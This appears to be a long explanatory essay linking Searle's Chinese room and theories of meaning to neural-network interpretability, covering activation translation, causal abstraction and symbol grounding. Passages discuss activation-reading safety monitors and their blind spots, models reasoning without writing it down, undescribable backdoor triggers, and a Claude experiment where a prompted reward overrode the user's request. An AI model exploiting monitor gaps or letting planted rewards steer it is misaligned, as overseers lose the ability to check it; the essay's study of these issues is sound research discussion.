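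Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and the line about grabbing a carrot. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one vector from the other, and added the scaled difference to the target's activations. Claude stopped ending the next line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", though the intervention succeeded only about half the time. Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the added vector may simply have made that word more likely.

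A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Claude for a random odd number, but instructions in the prompt offered a reward for even numbers, and Claude nearly always gave an even one. The researchers then changed only "reward" to "penalty" in the description of Claude's activations. Claude gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when the researchers added a random vector. This is better evidence that the description had captured something the network was using, because the edit changed the outcome without mentioning that outcome. But the original behavior was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

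The reconstructor may also explain part of the result. It is a language model that turns English into vectors, so it might produce an effective "penalty" vector even from a description that was wrong about the activations. One could test this by making the same edit to a description of unrelated text.

A version of the experiment would also work in the room. If the woman could edit the man's scratch paper, changing what she reads as "he stormed out" to "he asked for another", the room's answer to whether the customer ate the hamburger might change from no to yes. That would be good evidence that she had read the paper correctly, even though the man would still not know that the story involved a hamburger.

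### Monitors that read activations

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that translating activations into text is proving tractable, while a complete account of a network's mechanisms has proved difficult. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted its focus to work that can help with safety soon. Translation tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Lindsey, who also worked on the natural language autoencoders, says the tools are of interest because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only what they write may miss more.

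Describing a single vector takes about 500 tokens (pieces of words), which limits how widely Anthropic can use the autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. They also worry that some information in activations can't be put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behavior might be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

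A monitor can be useful even if no one has settled what activations mean, as long as it flags the right cases. But what the translator learned in training is also a practical problem. If the translator mostly recovers the input and fills in the rest from that training, it will flag texts that look suspicious, which a simpler monitor could do by reading them, and miss the cases that only the activations could reveal.

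## If a symbolic program can be mapped onto a network, is the network running it?

Labels and translations describe what is in a network at one moment, but some researchers look for a short program, with named variables and readable rules, that the network follows from input to answer. In the Chinese room argument, Searle concedes that a computer really runs its program and denies only that running it produces understanding. He later withdrew that concession. If he was right, "this network adds the first two numbers and then the third" is no more a fact about the network than the label "coffee" is.

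### A wall that runs a word processor

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle separates three questions: whether the brain is a digital computer, whether the mind is a program, and whether a computer could simulate the brain. He thinks the Chinese room has settled the question about the mind, and turns to whether the brain is a digital computer. His best-known example is the wall behind him, which has so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the structure of WordStar, an early word processor. He says the wall is therefore running WordStar, on the usual definition of computation.

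Searle takes this to show that syntax is observer-relative too. He wrote in his 1992 book that syntactic states "do not even exist except in the eyes of the beholder" (quoted in Endicott 2020, *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*).

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already offered a proof of a similar claim in 1988. He considers a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Suppose the machine alternates between two states, A and B, and we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because the radiation and gravity acting on it keep changing. So we can count its states in minutes 1, 3, 5 and 7 as A, and its states in minutes 2, 4 and 6 as B. The rock has then gone through the sequence ABABABA, as the machine would have. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input.

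Putnam also makes a more modest claim about machines with inputs and outputs, that anything that gives the right outputs for its inputs runs every automaton with those inputs and outputs. A rock doesn't answer questions, so this doesn't imply that it runs Schank's program. The modest claim matters more for neural networks, because a trained network does give the right outputs, and the dispute is about how it gets them.

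The philosopher Oron Shagrir explains why such results threaten computational theories of mind. If having a mind means running the right automaton, and a rock runs every automaton, then the rock has whatever organization gives people minds.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam's mapping matches only one run of the automaton. A rule such as "B follows A" has to hold whenever the system is in A, including in circumstances that never arose. If a truck had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state that Putnam never assigned to A or B. Most automata also have states that don't come up on a given run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those.

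Requiring the mapping to hold for runs that didn't happen isn't enough, as Chalmers himself shows. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably runs through a series of states, and a dial, which stays where it is set. For any automaton without input, we can map the clock's states at one dial setting to the run that happened, and its states at other settings to the runs that didn't. The mapping then holds for every run. Chalmers accepts this and concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind.

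Inputs make the trick harder but not impossible. Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number it receives, while another tests whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If someone adds a dial and a record of all past inputs to the first machine, it also satisfies the definition for the prime-tester. Chalmers calls this result "quite counterintuitive".

His remedy is to treat each state of a computation as a combination of many parts, such as the squares of a Turing machine's tape. Each part changes in a way that depends on the others. He requires each part of the automaton to correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the system must make the right transition for *every combination* of values that the parts could take. A wall would not meet this requirement for WordStar.

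Chalmers acknowledges one loophole, which is that every part of a system could store the complete previous state of all the parts. With three parts, such a system would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. He also warns against defining the parts by an arbitrary map of the whole system, since the requirement would then rule nothing out.

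Chalmers holds that most systems run more than one automaton, so an observer may choose among descriptions of a system but does not decide whether a given description fits.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects the appeal to what would have happened. He argues for a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system goes through the states that an automaton goes through on one run. This may matter for theories of mind, if one thinks that events that never occur can't affect what someone experiences. It matters much less for explaining a network, because researchers want to know what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried, and they can't learn that from a record of one run.

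### Moving a value from one run to another

We can't easily test what a rock would have done under other conditions. Researchers can test this in a network by overwriting any activation and letting the rest of the computation continue. *Causal abstraction* uses such interventions in a definition. A program is an abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's states into the program's, and changing a variable in the program has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the network.

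Researchers usually test this with the interchange intervention that Huang and colleagues used on GPT-2's neurons, but carry it out on the program as well as the network. Both run on one input, the *base*, except that one variable takes the value it would have had on another, the *source*. The test succeeds if

network(base, part ← its value on the source) = program(base, variable ← its value on the source)

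The share of tests that succeed is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it does so by computing S = a + b and then outputting S + c. The base input is (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), for which S is 9. Using the source's S in the base run, the program would output 9 + 3 = 12. If we copy the activations matched to S from the source run into the base run and the network also outputs 12, the match holds for that case.

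It holds for that case only, and this happens to be a poor case. The network might instead compute b + c and then add a, or compute a + c and then add b. All three programs predict 12 here. A source of (10, 0, 0) tells them apart:

| Program | Prediction with source (4, 5, 6) | Prediction with source (10, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| S = a + b, then S + c | 12 | 13 |
| T = b + c, then a + T | 12 | 1 |
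| U = a + c, then U + b | 12 | 12 |

We also have to find the matching activations. Suppose the network has one hidden layer with two units, where the first computes a + b + c, the second computes a + b − c, and the output copies the first. The base input gives activations of (6, 0), and the source input (4, 5, 6) gives (15, 3). Copying the first unit's source activation into the base run changes the output to 15, while copying the second unit's leaves it at 6, so neither unit by itself holds S.

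But S is half the sum of the two activations, and c is half their difference. Written as (S, c), the base is (3, 3) and the source is (9, 6). We replace the base's S with the source's to get (9, 3), then convert back to activations of (12, 6). The network outputs 12. With the source (10, 0, 0), the same procedure gives 13, as the program for S predicts.

The translation in this example is an *alignment map*. It has to be reversible, because researchers must turn the altered values back into activations. Here it only rotates the axes by 45 degrees and rescales them. In larger networks nobody can guess the map, so researchers train it. *Distributed alignment search*, a method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, adjusts a map until the network's answers under interventions match the program's as often as possible, then measures the accuracy on new tests. Researchers therefore choose the program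 first and then search for a map under which the network agrees with it.

### A spare unit makes room for another program

The two-unit network can't be running the program for T. Its activations are (6, 0) for both (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), although b + c is 5 for the first and 4 for the second, so no map can recover b + c from the layer's activations.

We now add a third hidden unit that copies a and has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the network's output. We can then compute b + c by subtracting the third activation from the first. To test the program for T, we replace that difference with its value on the source and leave the second and third activations unchanged. The base has activations (6, 0, 1), and on the source input (10, 0, 0) the difference is 10 − 10 = 0. The first activation must therefore become 0 + 1 = 1, and the network outputs 1, as the program for T predicts.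 The output will match the program's prediction for every base and every source.

The same network passes every possible test for S under one map and for T under another. Both maps use only addition, subtraction and scaling. Yet only S describes how the network gets its answer in any ordinary sense, since the reading for T depends on a unit that we could delete without changing any answer. Maps that only rotate the activations still recover S, but they can't use the spare unit in this way because they can't stretch or skew the axes.

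*Parasite Features* (2026) studies this problem in trained networks. A feature found with a linear map may be "parasitic", meaning it combines causally unrelated features that together behave like the variable a researcher was looking for. In one of its tests, some linear maps made it look as if the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were less prone to this, but they failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map.

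### Any program for the task, on any network that does it

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, removed the restriction to linear maps and proved that the test then becomes empty. Their theorem says that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

1. It is possible to list the inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts.
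2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the program's variables in the right order, with a unit left over in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The two-unit adder breaks the second assumption, which is why the program for T could fail to map onto it. Large language models probably come much closer to satisfying that assumption. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, lose no information when their weights are random and rounding is ignored.

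The fifth assumption is easy to miss when people summarize the result as "any network can be mapped to any algorithm". The theorem is closer to Putnam's modest result, in which a system counts as running any automaton that has the same inputs and outputs. It doesn't show that an adding network is running WordStar.

The proof relies on the map's freedom to choose activations. An interchange intervention creates a combination of values that may never occur in an ordinary run, and the map has to translate this combination back into activations. The inputs form a list, but the possible activations form a continuum, so some activation vectors are never produced by any input. By the third assumption, some of these vectors lead to whatever output the program requires, and the map sends each new combination to one of them. The map is like the codebook of the woman at the window, with a new entry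 for every new case.

The proof also makes each number in the translated layer encode the layer's complete state. This is Chalmers's loophole, in which each part of a system stores the state of all the others. A physical system would have to grow enormously to do that. The network in the proof doesn't, because a number with infinitely many decimal places can hold the complete state. Computers round their numbers, so the proof describes an idealized network.

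*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) explicitly draws the connection with Putnam and Searle. It notes that with unconstrained maps, every network implements every algorithm, even under the stricter causal and counterfactual requirements that philosophers had presumed would end triviality arguments.

### From the proof to real maps

A map that exists in principle may be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues trained different kinds of maps and measured how well each did. Their non-linear maps were neural networks in which each step is reversible.

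One task used four short lists of numbers. The network had to say whether "the first two lists are equal" and "the last two lists are equal" were both true or both false. Linear maps matched a small trained network to a program that computes the two equalities separately, but the match was much worse in the last of the network's three layers. Non-linear maps gave an almost perfect match in every layer. The most complex maps were over 80% accurate even on a network with random weights.

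The second task used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to somebody, and the model has to output "Juana". The candidate program has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% on the test for *untrained* models of every size. These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that do the task. An untrained model can't have been running a program for identifying recipients, so most of its score must have come from the map.

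The attempt failed for a program that merely copies the first list of numbers, with accuracy staying at about 50% on new tests. A map trained on only 1,000 examples matched more than 99% of them, so it could memorize those examples but not generalize to new ones. If its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees that a map exists for this program, but not that anyone can learn it.

### Hundreds of readings of six units

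Rival programs can also arise without powerful maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks so small that they could check nearly every possibility. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They started by deleting units and connections to see which *circuits*, or parts of the network, could compute XOR alone. They found 85 that did so perfectly. Then they tried to read the units in each circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 consistent readings.

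They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate programs and searching the network for places that might implement each one. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both", for instance, or as "a without b, or b without a". Both programs fit perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. The maps were simple, specifying only which ranges of activation count as 0 and which as 1.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they began with programs. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks.

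These counts probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat the same program in two places as two incompatible explanations, but if one layer passes a value to the next unchanged, the value really is in both places. Their finding that different programs fit the same network is harder to dismiss. We also shouldn't expect the definition to give a unique answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a given network and program generally have more than one map between them, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that perfect agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each variable is.

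Méloux and colleagues ask whether this matters. Physicists describe the same motions with Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different things but predict the same results. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that lets them do so. That is reasonable for a network with four possible inputs, because one can test them all. For a language model, it can matter which program the researcher believes, because two programs that give the same outputs on every test so far may give different outputs on the next prompt.

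### Do the restrictions have a reason behind them?

If unrestricted mappings can't show that a network is running a program, researchers have to restrict which mappings count. Searle could reply that this concedes his point, because whether the network runs the program then depends on a restriction somebody chose. His reply succeeds only if that choice is arbitrary.

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. This makes sense because the next layer starts by multiplying and adding, so it can pick out a direction in one step. A non-linear map may do computation that the network has not yet done and perhaps never will.

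There is some direct evidence that linear maps can help identify which program a network is running. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to follow one of two programs for the same logical task, so they knew the right answer. Linear maps gave a perfect score to the program used in training and about 75% to the other. When they trained a network on the second program instead, the first scored about 65%. Non-linear maps gave nearly perfect scores to both programs in both networks. But the training had put the program's variables in separate units, which is the easiest case for a linear map.

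Networks that learn their own representations may not be so tidy. Other researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A linear map can isolate the plane in which the circle lies, but position around the circle doesn't correspond to a single direction in that plane. So whether linear maps are suitable has to be tested for each network and variable. Sutter and colleagues say this too, and admit that they can't formally justify their own inclination towards linear maps.

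The map should also work on new inputs, because a program is a general rule. A claim that a network computes S = a + b covers all inputs, and a map that needs new entries for new cases hasn't captured that rule. When Sutter and colleagues trained their maps on one set of names and tested them on another, the maps no longer worked on the untrained Pythia model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still matched perfectly and linear ones did reasonably well.

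That is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on how new the inputs are. The earlier tests also used new sentences, though with familiar names, and the untrained model passed. In the task with lists of numbers, the test inputs were fresh random numbers, and a random network still scored over 80%. Presumably the map itself had learned to compare lists, a skill that carries over to new ones. Testing on new inputs detects a map that has memorized its answers, but not one that has learned the task.

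One proposal is to count a map's complexity against it. The same dispute arose over probes and led to Hewitt and Liang's random tags. The principle is sound, but nobody has a rule for how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. If a map with eight layers scores 100% and a linear one scores 90%, it isn't clear which to believe. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one more unit, and in their experiments simplicity couldn't narrow the candidates to a single explanation.

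Comparing the trained network with a random one, as Heap and colleagues recommend for labels, avoids having to decide how much extra complexity in a map a better fit justifies. Sutter's eight-layer maps made the program fit both networks almost perfectly, at least with familiar names. The linear maps did better on this comparison because their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability. But these scores were sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so the linear maps may have learned some of the task too.

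**A map should leave out parts that do nothing.** Deleting the adder's spare unit changes none of its answers, but b + c can no longer be read from the adder. This is a reason to reject the program for T that doesn't depend on which maps anyone prefers. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends similar precautions: give each variable its own separate part of the system, penalize maps that ignore real causal influences, and change several variables at once. According to the paper, these precautions reduce the problem of contrived maps but don't eliminate it. Few parts of a large network are completely idle, so the decision is seldom as clear as in the adder.

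Each restriction has some reason behind it, and the requirement to work on new inputs is close to being part of what "running a program" means. But these reasons don't give a rule that always picks one program. This supports only part of what Searle claimed, because once researchers have settled which maps count, it isn't up to them whether the program fits. They often test a program and find that it doesn't fit, whereas nobody has to test the claim that the wall runs one.

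### What each kind of evidence supports

Since the tests rarely single out one program, researchers need to be careful about what they conclude from them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims by a "ladder" of three kinds of evidence that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised. They illustrate it with a model's refusal of harmful requests:

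| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| *Association*: certain activations predict refusal | One can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| *Intervention*: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer affects refusal in the conditions tested | This is *the* mechanism of refusal, or it will work against new attacks |
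| *Counterfactual*: for one prompt that got past the model, a particular change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked on this prompt | It would work on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often describe one kind of evidence in terms that only the next kind would justify. Their examples include automated labels and circuits. Finding a circuit shows that removing it changes the model's behavior on certain prompts, but the behavior could still have another source.

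Researchers can run a network again on exactly the same prompt with one thing changed, which no doctor can do with a patient. The view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data therefore seems too pessimistic about single prompts. But researchers can't try every change on every prompt, and to fill in the rest they need a program they have reason to trust.

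Joshi and colleagues also recommend reporting which explanations the evidence doesn't distinguish. For the adder with the spare unit, interchange interventions can't separate S from T if every linear map is allowed, but only S remains if the maps are restricted to rotations. A researcher relying on the interventions alone can accurately report that "among rotations of this layer, only a + b passes," which others can check, but "the network computes a + b first" is too strong.

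The swap that made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento" was very close to an interchange intervention, with Oakland as the source and Dallas as the base. It tested a program that finds the state and then looks up its capital. The map consisted of features that Anthropic's researchers had trained to imitate the model in general, not to fit this program. That makes its success more persuasive than a high score from a map trained to fit the program, whatever it implies about the meaning of the "Texas" features. But the program leaves out the model's shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", so it describes only part of what the model does with the sentence.

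## What could make a network's internal state mean something, whoever is reading it?

Engineers say that neural networks process information, but on Searle's argument this doesn't show that the networks' internal states are about anything. In one sense of the phrase, processing information means handling information that means something to you, as a person does when she works through a sum or answers questions about a story. Searle says computers don't do this, because they only handle symbols by their shapes. In a weaker sense, the phrase requires only that something goes in, changes and comes out, and that an observer could describe it as information. Computers do process information in this sense, but so do typewriters, stomachs and rainstorms.

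The dilemma leaves out a middle case. Anyone who knows how many rings a tree has can work out its age, and the rings would match the age even if nobody had ever counted them. The coffee feature in the earlier invented example carries information in the same way. But this kind of correlation isn't enough for meaning, or a rainstorm would mean low air pressure. Philosophers disagree about what else is needed.

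Philosophers call the internal state that does the representing the *vehicle*, and what it represents its *content*. In the toy network, the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) is a vehicle, and coffee may be its content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" for both, so "we found a coffee feature" can sound like a discovery about content when it reports only a vehicle. They recommend that researchers draw on theories of content, which try to explain how a vehicle gets its particular content.

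### A robot with a man inside

One early proposal was to connect the program to the world. According to the *robot reply*, a computer that controlled a robot with a camera, arms and legs would have genuine understanding, even though Schank's story program did not.

Searle first observes that anyone who makes this reply gives up part of strong AI, because they admit that handling symbols isn't enough without causal links to the outside world. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still only matches shapes. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves as it does because of its wiring and program.

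The example shows that the man doesn't know where his symbols come from, but defenders of the robot reply never said he would. They can point to a symbol that arrives whenever a hamburger is in front of the camera and makes the robot reach for the hamburger. That symbol is connected to hamburgers without an outside reader, and the man's ignorance doesn't break the connection. But the robot reply doesn't explain why such a connection should amount to meaning. An automatic door has a sensor and a motor too, and Searle is surely right that it "knows when to open" only as a figure of speech.

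### A dictionary and an octopus

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how the symbols inside a system could have a meaning that isn't "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese, so that looking up one string of shapes leads only to more strings of shapes. An adult might eventually manage it, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, because she already knows a language and a good deal about the world. Someone learning a *first* language this way could never begin, and Harnad thinks a purely symbolic program is in that position.

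Harnad's solution is to connect some symbols to the senses. A system would store copies of the shapes that horses project onto its sensors, then learn which features of those shapes distinguish horses from everything else. The word "horse" would name whatever the resulting detector picks out. Such names could then be used to define other words, so that "zebra" means a horse with stripes. Harnad thought neural networks were good candidates for learning the detectors.

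A language model that has learned only from text has no such detectors. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but becomes very good at predicting which signals follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers in the other's place. It has never seen a coconut or a tree, so its messages about such things seem to mean something only to the person who reads them.

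Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult, but language models already gave plausible answers to such questions. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) revise the story so that the octopus answers both islanders, who may never notice the switch. The revised story doesn't depend on any claim about what language models can't do. Like Searle's argument, it only requires readers to agree that perfect answers could still be meaningless.

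Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that Harnad's solution misses the point. They distinguish five things that people call *grounding*:

- *referential*: a connection between a representation and the thing it is about
- *sensorimotor*: a connection between a word and stored sights, sounds or movements
- *relational*: a connection between a word and other words
- *communicative*: agreement between speakers about what they are discussing
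- *epistemic*: a connection to a database of facts

Only referential grounding connects anything to the world. Connecting "horse" to a stored image of a horse doesn't explain what makes the image about horses. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved for language models.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish sensory input from reference by imagining a network that learns to predict the next moment in recordings of everything that people see, hear, feel and do over a lifetime. It would link "football" to the feeling of kicking and the look of a pitch. But as with a language model, its only connection to the world would be through records of what other people did there. This is a good reason not to assume that adding cameras would be enough for reference. The example damages Harnad's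 position less than they suggest, because a robot that learned from real horses would have causal links to horses as well as images of them.

### Why a meaning has to allow for mistakes

Suppose someone sees a cow on a dark night and takes it for a horse. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used such cases to show the problem with saying that a state means whatever causes it. If both horses and cows on dark nights cause her "horse" state, then on this theory the state means "horse or cow on a dark night", and she has made no mistake. The same reasoning would turn every possible mistake into a correct use of a more complicated concept. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or".

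The coffee feature's 70 firings on texts about tea raise the same problem, since they are mistakes only if the feature means "coffee" rather than "coffee or tea". A theory of content has to provide a way to tell which it means, or at least explain why there is no right answer.

The ability to misrepresent also separates representing from reacting. A forester who counts rings may misjudge the age of a tree that grew none in a drought year, but the tree itself isn't mistaken. A belief that there is a horse outside, however, can itself be false, even if nobody checks it.

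### Causes, roles and resemblances

On the simplest theories, a state means whatever regularly causes it, or whatever it carries information about. Besides the disjunction problem, these theories have the problem that a state can have too many causes. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, points out that uses of the word "gold" are causally connected to jewelers' shops, chemistry textbooks and undiscovered fakes as well as to gold. Following Putnam's later work, Müller argues that one can pick out the metal only by appealing to a speaker's desire to refer to it. But that desire is already about gold, and the theory was supposed to explain how a state comes to be about something.

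Fodor tried to repair the causal theory by saying that mistakes depend on correct cases. Cows on dark nights set off the "horse" state only because horses do, but horses would still set it off if cows never did. For the coffee feature, this would mean asking whether its response to tea depends on its response to coffee, but not the other way round. The question is sensible, but there is no agreed way to answer it for a network.

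Other theories say that a state gets its content from its *role in inference*. Someone who can't infer "unmarried" from "bachelor" hasn't understood the word "bachelor". These theories work very well for "and". If a state leads a system to accept a combined statement exactly when it accepts both halves, there is hardly anything more to meaning "and". For "coffee", they face the problem of Harnad's dictionary again, since a web of inferences might be fully consistent without being connected to anything in the world. They also need to specify which inferences count. If all of them do, two networks that disagree about whether coffee is good for the heart can't both have a state that means coffee.

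A third kind of theory explains meaning by *structural resemblance*. A map of a city represents it partly because the distances on the map match the distances on the ground. Language models contain similar matches. In an experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, researchers showed GPT-3 how a few color words correspond to the numerical codes that screens use, and the model then did well on color words it hadn't been shown. The model evidently represents red as closer to orange than to green, as the codes do.

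But such matches are easy to find. Three states that stand for red, orange and yellow match hot, warm and mild just as well. If we can choose any mapping, almost anything matches almost anything, as with Searle's wall. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore accept resemblance as only part of an account of content.

### What a state is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because pumping kept animals alive, and so hearts spread. A heart that stops still has this function but fails to perform it. *Teleosemantics*, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan did much to develop, explains meaning the same way. A state means "horse" if it exists because earlier states of its kind were useful in responding to horses. Such a state malfunctions when a cow triggers it.

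According to the abstract of the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), a system's states are referentially grounded if they meet two conditions:

1. They stand in appropriate causal-informational relations to the world.
2. They have a history of selection that has given them the function of carrying this information.

In a network, training does the selecting, which suggests a way to decide whether the feature's meaning includes tea. If firing on tea helped the network predict words in texts about tea, training would have tended to preserve that response, and the feature probably means something like "coffee or tea". If the response never helped and training merely failed to remove it, the 70 firings are mistakes.

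History doesn't always determine a single meaning, though. Frogs snap at flies, and also at small dark pellets. Frogs with the relevant brain state ate more flies, but nearly every small dark moving thing in their ponds was a fly, so the history of selection fits both "fly" and "small dark moving thing" as the state's meaning. A theory based on history also makes meaning depend on facts that can't affect what a system does now. If a random number generator happened to produce the weights of a trained network, the copy would behave identically, but on this theory its states would mean nothing.

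Searle's deeper objection, from a 1995 book, is that functions are themselves observer-relative. Hearts cause blood to circulate, but saying that they are *for* circulating it assumes that survival matters. Networks look more vulnerable to this objection than hearts do, since people decide what the training should reward. Commenting on a blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wojciech Kryszak makes the related point that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until they succeed, and that, as with networks, a person judges the success.

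However, people who choose a goal don't necessarily choose the internal states that serve it. A shepherd who breeds dogs for herding doesn't choose which cells in the dogs' brains respond to sheep, and may not know that such cells exist. If breeding can give those cells a function, training can probably give a function to a network state that nobody planned.

### Interpretation and biology

Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, thought that a system has whatever beliefs we need to attribute to it in order to predict its behavior well. On his view, some interpretations are better than others because they predict better, but when two predict equally well, no further fact makes one of them correct.

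Dennett's example is a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. Inserting a quarter puts it into a state we can call Q. A metal slug of the right size also produces Q, and we say that the slug has fooled the machine. Then somebody ships the machine to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight. At first we might say that the local coin fools it too. But once people install such machines in Panama *because* they accept the local coin, Q means the local coin, and an American quarter would fool the machine, even though nothing inside it has changed. Dennett thinks that our own states get their meaning in much the same way, with evolution in place of the people who install the machines. The main difficulty is that this seems to leave undecided what some states mean, including some of our own, and many people find it hard to believe that there is no fact about whether they are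 thinking of coffee.

Searle holds that original content depends on the causal powers of the brain. He compares intentionality to lactation and photosynthesis, which also depend on particular chemistry, and nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk. But he doesn't identify the powers, so nobody can check whether a given machine has them. We know only that brains have them and, if the Chinese room argument works, that running a program isn't enough to have them. The comparison with milk also assumes that meaning is a kind of product, when it might be more like the answer to a calculation. A simulated calculation of 7 × 8 still gives the real answer, 56.

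### Harding's three conditions

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned some of these ideas into tests for language models. In her account, a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets three conditions:

1. *Information*: the pattern carries information about the property.
2. *Use*: the rest of the network uses that information to do its task.
3. *Misrepresentation*: the pattern could represent the property wrongly.

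Researchers can test the first condition with a probe, and the second by removing the information and checking whether the network does worse. To test the third, they have to produce a mistake on purpose. For example, they might run the network on a text about tea, change the activations so that the probe reads "coffee", and see whether the later layers continue as if the text were about coffee.

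Harding's third test is more demanding than Freiesleben's two conditions because it requires the particular wrong answer that the false content would lead to. The better coffee feature in Llama passed Freiesleben's conditions, and the swap that made Claude answer "Sacramento" came close to passing Harding's test. But a researcher picks the property before testing, and the conditions rule out many labels without leaving exactly one. "Coffee" and "hot drink with caffeine" might both pass, and the conditions alone don't determine which of them the pattern was wrong about.

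### Whether text can connect a network to the world

Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it. They learned the word from teachers and books, whose authors learned it from others, and the chain eventually reaches someone who handled the metal. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model is one more link in such a chain. People wrote its training text while dealing with the world, and the text reflects those dealings. In "Veni, vidi, vici", for instance, the order of the words matches the order of the events.

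For the second of their two conditions, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. This training aims partly to make answers accurate, and the accuracy of an answer about uranium depends on facts about uranium. They say that if an internal state survives fine-tuning because it helps the model give true answers, it has the function of carrying information about the world.

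The argument is weakest where people grade the answers. Raters reward answers that look true to them, so if they share a false belief about uranium, training will favor states that track that belief. Even if raters are right about most things, the state might mean "what raters accept" just as well as "what is true", which is the frog's problem again. Developers can avoid using raters by checking answers automatically, as they do with code, but this works for far fewer subjects.

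Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models understand anything. They accept that a network's contents may be "alien", since it could track features of the world that are useful for prediction but have no fitting human word. If so, a state could have a meaning of its own while every label for it could be wrong. They suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough to give states meaning without fine-tuning. Their most plausible example is a network that learns a board game.

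### The network that learned Othello

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player captures a straight line of the opponent's discs by placing a disc at one end when the player already has a disc at the other, and the captured discs change color. Every move has to capture at least one disc, so which moves are legal depends on the whole board.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves. The main version learned from 20 million games in which a program had chosen legal moves at random. Each game was a sequence of symbols, one for each square played, and the network was trained to predict the next symbol. The training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only about once in 10,000 tries. It did almost as well on games with an opening that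 the researchers had left out of the training data, so it hadn't simply memorized games.

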